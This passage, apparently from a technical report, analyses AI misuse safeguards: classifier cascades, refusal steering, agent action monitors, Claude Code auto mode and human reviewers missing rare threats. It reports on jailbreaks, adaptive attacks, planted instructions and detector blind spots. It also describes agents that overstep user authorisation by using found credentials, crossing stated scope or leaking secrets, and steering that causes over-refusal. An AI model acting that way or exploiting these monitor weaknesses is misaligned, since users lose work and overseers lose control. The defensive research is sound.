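Anthropic ran the final system in a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service, on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of what it received. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

The computing cost fell to 3.5% of the old system's, which roughly agrees with the other published figures. Running the newer second-stage classifier on all traffic would cost about 50% as much as the old system, so running it on the 5.5% of traffic that is escalated would cost about 2.8% as much. Anthropic puts the added cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. On the recorded attacks, the researchers had reported a hundredfold saving over running the larger classifier on everything. With 5.5% of real traffic escalated, the saving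 can be at most about 18-fold, unless the escalated exchanges are unusually short.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. How much the two rates differ depends on how many queries are harmful. The flag rate amounts to 500 flags per million queries. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 100 of those flags would be correct and the false positive rate would be 0.04%. If one in a million were harmful, at most one of the 500 would be correct. In either case, the false positive rate cannot be meaningfully above 0.05%, which is far better than the 1% typical of research detectors. The flag rate does not measure misses, because a system that missed every attack could have the same rate.

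### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system, a practice known as red-teaming, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five of the eight at least half as well as an unprotected model would. The table gives their results, with exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts on the assumption that failures follow a Poisson distribution:

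| System | Computing cost | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | 95% interval | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% |

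The final system has the lowest observed failure rate, but its interval contains most of the interval for the oldest system. Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. The two systems had 14 serious failures between them, and the final system received 22% of their combined attempts. If both were equally strong, the final system would have had one failure or none about 15% of the time. The data therefore suggest that it improves on the oldest system but do not establish this, and they do not clearly distinguish it from the exchange classifier or the earlier cascade.

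Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat attempts as independent when one person may submit thousands of variations on an idea. The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the two later systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with marking guides, which should have made attacks easier. The systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers discuss only one such comparison and expected the difference to matter little there.

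The final system refused 0.050% of traffic, slightly more than the 0.036% refused by the cascade it replaced, a difference of 140 queries per million. Anthropic accepted this increase in exchange for an eightfold reduction in computing. With so much traffic, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but a change in the traffic could. The paper describes the refusal rates as coming from each system's first week in production, but its text attributes the final system's 0.05% to a month of shadow deployment.

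Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 study. For the new paper, the researchers measured their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that figure to 0.05% is about 32%. Neither comparison is perfect, but both measurements in the second come from the same paper.

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result, because it is large and follows from the design. I see no evidence in the failure counts that it weakened the safeguard, but with only one failure in 198,000 attempts, a moderate loss of robustness could go undetected.

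### What the tests reveal about misses

Recorded attacks allow a fair comparison of detectors because each one faces the same prompts, but people wrote those prompts to beat older systems. An attacker facing a new detector will see which attempts fail and adjust. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks. A miss rate of 1.4% on old attacks is therefore best read as a lower estimate of a determined attacker's success rate.

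Paid red-teaming includes this adaptation, but it does not measure a miss rate either. Most of the 198,000 attempts were made while searching for an attack that worked, and no one knows how they compare with the harmful queries in ordinary traffic. An attack that produced detailed answers to only five of the eight questions did not count as a serious failure, although a real attacker might need only one. The failure rate per attempt also does not account for attackers reusing a method that works.

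No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. By the 3 ÷ n rule, that is consistent with a true rate of up to one per 580 hours, and a small team could work that many hours in a few weeks. The rule assumes that future attackers resemble the participants, but they may not. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A state or a well-funded group might also have more skill and more to gain than someone competing for $35,000.

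Tests of a classifier also cannot show whether it is running. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through no matter how good the classifiers were, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and this would not have affected any of the results above.

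Running a second detector on real traffic can reveal some misses that tests cannot. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse just after responding. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier gave high priority. Since June 2026, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

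That discovery is direct evidence of misses in a deployed system, which red-teaming could not have supplied. The 78% covers only conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, so it is not a recall figure for all misuse. If the conversations that classifier missed are also harder for Claude to recognise, true recall is lower, by an amount that can't be measured from either detector's records.

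## Experiments that alter a model only when a detector fires

A cascade that ends in a block stops every harmful answer it flags. Other safeguards let the model respond but alter its activations to make it more likely to refuse. With these, a harmful answer can get through if the detector misses it or if the model doesn't refuse even with its activations altered.

The usual technique is activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations in some of the model's layers:

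new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) combined each of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 pairs of typical response openings, one refusing and one complying. It recorded the model's activations on these combinations and extracted the direction that best separated refusal from compliance as a refusal vector. The method needs no retraining, but adding the vector on every prompt also blocks harmless requests. Hermes 2 Pro, an open model, went from refusing 19% of harmful prompts to 98%, and from 1% of harmless prompts to 92%.

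Steering can also make a model less accurate. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a feature that was active when Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and fixed it at a high value. The model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 69% to 36%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 83% to 36%. The researchers found no refusals in these tests. The model gave wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. Amplifying an unrelated philosophy feature also reduced accuracy, so the damage probably comes from the steering method rather than from refusal. A false alarm can therefore harm a user more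 than a visible refusal would, because the user may get a wrong answer with no sign that a safeguard caused it.

### Steering on a condition

Lee and colleagues' solution, conditional activation steering, builds its detector the same way it builds the steering vector. They had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, matched each prompt with an ordinary instruction, and extracted a "condition vector" that separates the two groups. When a prompt arrives, the system computes the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the condition vector. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system adds the refusal vector throughout the answer.

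A grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. The check runs once, on the prompt, so a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt cannot trigger steering.

The researchers tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of each group that the models refused:

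| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, conditional | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
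| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

For most models, intervening only when the detector fired kept most of the gain on harmful prompts and removed nearly all the extra refusals of harmless ones. However, the test favoured the detector because its prompts were similar to the training prompts. The harmless prompts in both sets came from Alpaca, and the harmful test prompts came from Sorry-Bench, the benchmark on which the harmful training prompts were modelled.

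### Why the best F1 score gives the wrong threshold

The F1 score can be written as

F1 = 2 × flagged harmful queries ÷ (all flagged queries + all harmful queries).

Flagging one more query with probability p of being harmful adds an average of 2p to the numerator of this fraction and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current score. If the best achievable F1 is 0.9, the search sets the threshold at a 45% probability of harm, however serious a miss or a false alarm is.

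That 45% also applies only to the data used in the search, half of which was harmful. On such data, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, so the system steers even when a benign prompt is slightly more likely than a harmful one to produce the score. If one real query in 10,000 is harmful, the earlier decision rule justifies this threshold only when B is about 12,000 times C.

Running the search on realistic traffic would not solve the problem. With so few harmful queries, the best F1 might be only 0.1, and the search would then flag queries with more than a 5% probability of harm. That threshold is right only if B is 19 times C, and for a serious harm that ratio is far too low. An operator who maximises F1 accepts a ratio of B to C that depends on the mix of harmful and harmless queries in the test data.

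The test results for Hermes 2 Pro show how much the accuracy of refusals depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. With conditional steering, the model refused 375 harmful prompts and 12 harmless ones, so 97% of its refusals were correct. In a million queries with 100 harmful ones, the same rates would produce about 83 correct refusals and 24,000 mistaken ones, so only 0.35% of refusals would be correct. Compared with no steering, conditional steering would add 64 correct refusals and about 14,000 mistaken ones, or roughly 220 mistakes for each extra harmful prompt refused. An operator might accept that ratio if the harm were grave enough, but the estimate of 14,000 is rough because it comes from only seven additional refusals in 500 harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues did not measure how other thresholds would change these figures.

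The threshold may also work badly on benign prompts unlike those in the search. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied the grid search to Llama 3.1 and found that the resulting detector flagged many ordinary mathematics questions. A different detector, which compared prompts with typical harmful and harmless examples, instead missed many harmful prompts.

Accuracy tests can miss these false alarms. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected prompts that had drawn harmful answers from particular models, and generated ten benign neighbours for each, with a similar structure or the same alarming words. They tested four steering methods, including conditional steering, and found that refusals of the benign neighbours could rise severely while MMLU scores hardly changed. Few MMLU questions resemble a dangerous request, so MMLU provides little evidence of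 how steering affects the users a detector is most likely to flag by mistake.

### Detector errors and failed interventions

A harmful prompt can end in a refusal because the detector flags it and steering works, or because the detector misses it and the unaltered model refuses anyway. Adding the two gives

share refused = recall × success rate + (1 − recall) × unaltered model's refusal rate on missed prompts,

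where the success rate is the share of flagged harmful prompts that the steered model refuses. The last term cannot exceed the share of all harmful prompts that the unaltered model would refuse. The system's safety is therefore at most recall times success rate, plus whatever the model refuses without help. If the unaltered model refuses nothing, 95% recall and a 70% success rate stop 66.5% of harmful prompts, and even a perfect detector would stop only 70%.

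O'Brien and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of imperfect recall. They used a separate language model to classify each prompt and steered Phi-3 Mini only if the classifier judged the prompt unsafe:

| | No steering | Always steered | Steered if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| MMLU score | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
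| School mathematics score | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

The classifier restored most of the lost ability, but it also let through unsafe prompts that constant steering would have stopped. Refusals fell by ten points, so the classifier must have missed at least a tenth of the unsafe prompts. The remaining loss on MMLU is about 8% of the loss under constant steering, as expected if the classifier flagged about 8% of the exam questions.

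Recall may be lower in real use. The team that wrote these safe and unsafe prompts also built the classifier, and O'Brien and colleagues expect jailbreaks that fool a classifier to also defeat the steering that depends on it. The classifier has seven billion parameters, more than Phi-3 Mini, so this version loses much of steering's advantage in compute.

### Moving a threshold to another language

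*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured detector errors and failed interventions separately in languages with little training text. Three open models refused only 44% of harmful prompts in six such languages, including Swahili and Amharic, compared with 88% in ten languages with plentiful training text, including English and Japanese. The models' activations still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in the six languages, but the harmful prompts had lower scores, so a threshold set on English could miss them.

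The researchers trained a small classifier on activations from the ten languages and chose its threshold by F1. For two of the models, it transferred well to the other six languages. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 29% to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 84% for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safeguard lowered it from 32% to 24%.

This could happen because the method also steers the model on prompts that the classifier does not flag. It adds a "harmfulness direction" to the activations for flagged prompts, which encourages refusal, and removes that direction for all others. A harmful prompt that the classifier misses is therefore less likely to be refused than it would be without steering. The upper limit given above still holds if steering on unflagged prompts never causes a refusal, but the system may fall well short of it.

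Recalibrating with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language raised Llama's refusals to 48%. The researchers' breakdown of the results after recalibration gives the terms of the formula:

| Model | Recall | Refused when flagged | Refused when missed | All harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 84.5% | 70% | 22% | 62.6% |
| Gemma | 90.6% | 99% | 9% | 90.8% |
| Llama | 67.9% | 61% | 20% | 48.0% |

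Steering almost always works on Gemma once the detector fires, so Gemma needs a better detector, whereas Qwen needs a better intervention. An intervention that never failed would raise Qwen's refusals to 88% with the present detector. A perfect detector would raise them only to about 70%, assuming that steering worked equally well on the prompts the present one misses. In Amharic, the detector flagged 84% of the harmful prompts sent to Qwen, but Qwen still answered most of the flagged prompts.

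An operator can measure how well the intervention would work if the detector missed nothing by steering every prompt in a harmful test set. Aziz and colleagues did this on a separate collection of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages, and refusals rose by only two to four percentage points over steering when the classifier fired. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 68.1% to 71.5%, so most of its remaining failures came from the intervention. The true refusal rates may be somewhat lower, because the model that judged the answers tended to misclassify compliance as refusal.

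Recalibration also led Qwen to refuse more harmless prompts. The added examples raised its refusal rate by 7.6 percentage points on harmful prompts and 3.8 points on harmless ones. This counted as an improvement because the researchers ranked methods by the harmful-prompt refusal rate minus the harmless-prompt rate, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight. But if one query in 10,000 were harmful, the change would produce about 5,000 more mistaken refusals for each additional correct one.

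### The same detector with different interventions

One whole system may outperform another because it detects more harm or because it responds more effectively. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by connecting the same detector to three interventions. The detector is a small neural network that reads Gemma-2-9B's activations at each token and divides them into safe and unsafe regions. One intervention adds a fixed vector when the activations enter the unsafe region, and another removes their component along a fixed direction. The third, the paper's own method BarrierSteer, calculates each time the smallest change that moves the activations towards the safe region at a set rate.

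| Intervention when the detector fires | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Add a fixed vector | 18.2% |
| Remove a fixed direction | 12.5% |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0% |

BarrierSteer can stop an attack only if the detector fires, so the detector must have fired on every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Until it first fires, the model's answer is the same whichever intervention is used. The detector therefore also triggered the fixed methods on these attacks, and they failed mainly because their corrections were too weak. Adding the fixed vector prevented only about 7% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, and removing the fixed direction prevented 36%. Applying these two methods at every token gave similar results, with attack success rates of 19.0% and 13.6% respectively.

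These attacks used the same techniques as the detector's training data, but with different harmful requests. When attackers adapted their prompts to the defended model, 53% of attacks succeeded, down from 70% without a defence, and the result varied widely between training runs. The published results do not show how many of the successful attacks escaped the detector and how many overcame the correction.

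*GAPS* (2026) attributes more of the benefit to deciding when to steer. Its method decides separately for each neuron, steering only those whose current activation is more likely under the unwanted concept than under the wanted one. Most of its improvement came from this check. This is compatible with Tran and colleagues' result, because choosing which neurons to alter also changes the correction applied to the model.

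Stronger corrections can compensate for a weak intervention, but they make false alarms more damaging. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, increasing BarrierSteer's strength to a hundred times its usual setting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 38%. An operator who changes the strength therefore also needs to reconsider the detector's threshold, because the change affects both the harm averted and the damage done by a false alarm.

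## Detectors that stop AI agents and ask a person

An AI agent does a task through a series of actions, or "tool calls", such as running a command, editing a file or posting a message. A detector can check each action before it takes effect. If the detector fires, the system can refuse the action, halt the task or ask a person to decide. A task can contain hundreds of actions, so a false positive rate that would be excellent for single chatbot queries can interrupt most tasks. The people who answer the alarms also make errors, and miss a larger share of real threats when threats are rare.

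### From actions to tasks

False alarms add up over the actions in a task, as they do over the messages in a conversation. If errors are independent and the false positive rate per action is p, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False positive rate per action | 50 actions | 100 actions | 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
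| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To interrupt no more than 1% of harmless 500-action tasks, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 50,000 actions.

A detector's errors within a task are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without independence, a detector that wrongly flags a share p of actions can flag anywhere from p to n × p of harmless tasks with n actions each. With a rate of 0.1% and 500 actions, the range is 0.1% to 50%. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using whole tasks. One way is to record the detector's highest score in each of a set of harmless tasks and set the threshold at the highest of those scores. This takes at least 59 independent tasks to give 95% confidence that the detector will flag no more than 5% of future harmless tasks, however many actions each contains.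 One of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless tasks, too few to certify even a 10% rate, so Gao set no threshold.

A detector that ranks cases well can still be useless at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms acceptably low. In another of Gao's tests, an agent read material containing planted instructions and made ten attempts at each task. A probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent did something unsafe. Thresholds meant to raise false alarms on 10% of tasks raised them on 19% to 20%.

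Long tasks can also make attacks easier to detect. If an attack takes three suspicious steps and the detector has an independent 50% chance of flagging each one, it flags 87.5% of attacks, though sometimes only after earlier steps have done damage. When a single action does the harm, such as posting a password, the detector has only one chance to flag it.

### Keeping security agents within their scope

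A company that hires someone to attack its network authorises attacks on some machines and forbids others. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode, 2026) tested whether language models can enforce such limits on AI agents. Agents built on five models attempted tasks in which the most direct route to the goal crossed a stated boundary. The researchers collected 100 attempts containing 4,897 tool calls. Five professional penetration testers labelled every call, and their majority vote classed 7.7% as violations.

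Eight models then acted as judges, accepting or rejecting each call. The researchers varied the information each judge received, from just a fixed policy and the proposed call to the full record of the task. With only the policy and the call, seven of the eight caught almost no violations, and the median recall was 0.5%. Adding the user's request, which states the limits for that job, raised recall to between 60% and 94%. The same command can be allowed against one server and forbidden against another, so a judge that isn't given the limits has the kind of blind spot that Qian's coupling lemma describes.

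Caldwell and colleagues recommend one configuration for operators who need to control costs and another for those who cannot tolerate misses. The last two rows of the table follow from their results:

| | GLM-5.2, shown the request and earlier calls | Claude Opus 4.8, shown the request only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87% | 94% |
| Precision | 50% | 39% |
| Flag rate | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Cost per 1,000 calls | $3.22 | $4.20 |
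| False positive rate | about 7% | about 12.5% |
| False alarms in an average task of 49 calls | about 3 | about 6 |

The judge costs 16 to 21 cents per average task, so the interruptions probably cost far more. Switching from the first configuration to the second adds about nine false alarms for each extra violation caught. That seems worthwhile if a violation could be a crime, but that ratio depends on tasks designed to tempt the agents. If one call in 1,000 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, switching would add about 750 false alarms per extra catch, and only about 1% of the flags from either configuration would be correct.

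Showing the judges the earlier calls raised GLM-5.2's recall from 79% to 87% and its precision from 40% to 50%, but lowered Opus 4.8's recall from 94% to 86%. The judges answered only yes or no, so an operator could not restore Opus's recall by lowering a threshold.

Some of the apparent errors are matters of opinion, since the five testers disagreed on 12% of calls. When the researchers scored each tester against the majority of the others, the average F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the best judge. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not test whether an attacker could manipulate the judges through material the agent reads.

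### Agents about to leak a secret

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe meant to catch a harmful action before the agent writes it. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, and was told never to share it. A second agent, acting as a colleague, openly pressed for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times before giving in. The probe read the first agent's activations just before each model call produced any output.

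Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent refused throughout. About 2% of all calls in the test were leaks, and 24% of the probe's flags were correct. A smaller share of flags would be correct where leaks are rarer.

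A commercial language-model monitor without special training caught only 26% of the leaks at a similar flag rate. A simple text classifier trained on the same labelled calls ranked them almost as well as the probe, which suggests that most of the probe's advantage came from training rather than from access to activations. The probe also fired on nearly every disclosure made just after the agent read the secret, including disclosures that the rules allowed. It could therefore raise many more false alarms in ordinary office work, where agents often share information legitimately, than it did in this test.

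The 5% threshold would halt agents too often. Episodes without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls, so if errors were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because the flags were clustered in fewer episodes. An operator cannot calculate the per-episode rate from the per-call rate alone, because it also depends on how much the flags cluster.

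When Raghav raised the threshold so that the probe flagged only about one refusing episode in 20, the probe caught just 26% of leaking episodes. That result is probably optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes, and only 51 of them ended without a leak. A threshold set on the training episodes flagged 29% of refusing test episodes instead of 5%. Requiring a text detector to agree with the probe did not help. The best pair caught nine leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught ten.

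Raghav suggests using both a low threshold that sends single calls for a closer look and a high one that halts the agent. This fits the earlier rule that each intervention needs its own threshold, since halting a harmless task is far more disruptive than checking one message. The closer look should use different information from the first check, such as the drafted message, because a second check on the same input added nothing in these tests.

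### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Auto mode replaces most of them with a cascade of checks. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without a check. For other actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

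| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The test of the two-stage detector used 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by using credentials it happened to find. The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but misses about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. The overall miss rate was 17%, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

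In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. As in ScopeJudge, the hard part is working out what the user authorised.

If the classifier checks 100 actions in a session, a 0.4% false positive rate gives a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic makes these errors less disruptive by letting the agent continue. Claude receives the reason for the refusal and tries a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The system asks the user to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At this rate, three independent false alarms would almost never occur in a row, but an agent that keeps retrying the same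 harmless step could easily reach the limit.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a refusal. That figure includes correct refusals as well as false ones, so the share of sessions with a false alarm must be lower.

The announcement also reports that none of 720 attacks using planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the detector works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest models without it. At that rate, fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts.

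### People who approve almost everything

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly every command were safe, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. To measure how often people miss a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

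Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with alarm fatigue, though people who get through 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue cannot fully explain the misses, because testers missed more than four fifths of dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so having them check everything it passed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If auto mode had instead sent the commands it flagged to the testers for a final decision, and they had behaved as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%. People would probably look harder at a rare request marked as dangerous, but the operator would have to test that before letting them overrule the detector.

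The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so the study probably understates the care people take with important systems. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. The 13.6% figure is still too low for an operator to assume that a person will catch what a detector misses. Some users avoid the alarms altogether, as the chemical plant operators described earlier did. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

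### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport security and medical screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The effect can be stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

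The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they later reviewed all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were positive.

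When targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's threshold for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find.

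A higher threshold can be correct. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, when the base rate falls from 50% to 1% and the harm from each kind of error stays the same, the evidence needed to justify an alarm rises 99-fold. A problem arises when the operator considers a miss thousands of times worse than a false alarm but the reviewer, who sees mostly false alarms, acts as if the two were about equally bad.

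The share of real threats among the cases reviewers see equals the precision of the detector that feeds them. In the million-query example, a single detector would give reviewers 95 harmful queries among 10,094. If they missed 30% of them, as Wolfe's participants did when 1% of images contained a target, they would catch about 66. The two-stage cascade with independent errors would give them 90 harmful queries among 190. If they missed 7%, as participants did when targets were common, they would catch about 84. The whole system would therefore catch about 18 more harmful queries, even though the extra automatic stage misses five. The exact gain is uncertain because reading text differs from searching images, but an operator who ignores reviewers' errors will undervalue precision.

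### Remedies that researchers have tested

Most attempts to make people better at finding rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven manipulations by Wolfe's group, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other failures, such as showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at. Asking people to pick the item most like the target removed the low-prevalence effect, but this method produces a suspect in every image. When researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

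Becker and colleagues had more success with seeding, mixing known targets into the work and telling people afterwards that a target was present. Airports do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In one seeding experiment, 32 students searched for two kinds of rare target among 24 shapes. Seeding raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms.

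In an experiment where all the seeded cases contained one kind of target, people became better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that they improved because they looked sooner at items resembling the targets they had been seeing, not because they inspected more items. Reviewers trained on known attacks may therefore become no better at noticing a new one, so an operator would need to vary the seeded cases and keep adding new types.

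Seeding also takes up review time. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues added 50 known targets to 250 ordinary images, which raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue of 10,094 flags with 95 harmful queries, the operator would have to add about 3,240 known cases, which would take 270 hours to review at five minutes each. Far fewer would be enough to measure how many threats reviewers miss, which the operator needs to know anyway.

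*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding images with known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, so seeding may not be the best use of a second reading, either. Laboratory studies disagree about whether a second reader reduces the effect of rarity, and Becker and colleagues note that adding one can be prohibitively expensive. Misleading reviewers about their performance can make them overcorrect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer.

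An operator can also change what people review. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read and challenge some requests. A person might approve the plan and its limits once, while a detector checks the hundreds of actions that follow.

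## OpenAI's tiered monitors and rerouting

OpenAI's main safeguard against biological misuse is a cascade of monitors. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the version built for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks. A fast "topical classifier" first checks whether content concerns biology, not whether it is harmful. Content about biology then goes to a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. This model compares the content with a written policy and decides whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

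The policy separates help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders, from "high-risk dual use" help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent. The monitor is meant to flag both and let general scientific explanations through. High-risk dual use includes work on vaccines, so the monitor can stop a vaccine researcher without making an error under the policy. Its precision is therefore the share of flags that match the policy, and the share of flagged users who mean harm could be far lower.

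According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), blocking an answer triggers an automated review of the activity, with human review when necessary. OpenAI can then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

### What the two recall figures measure

OpenAI tested the two stages separately, on very different material:

| Stage | Test set | Recall | Precision |
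|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Content resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels for biology and non-biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
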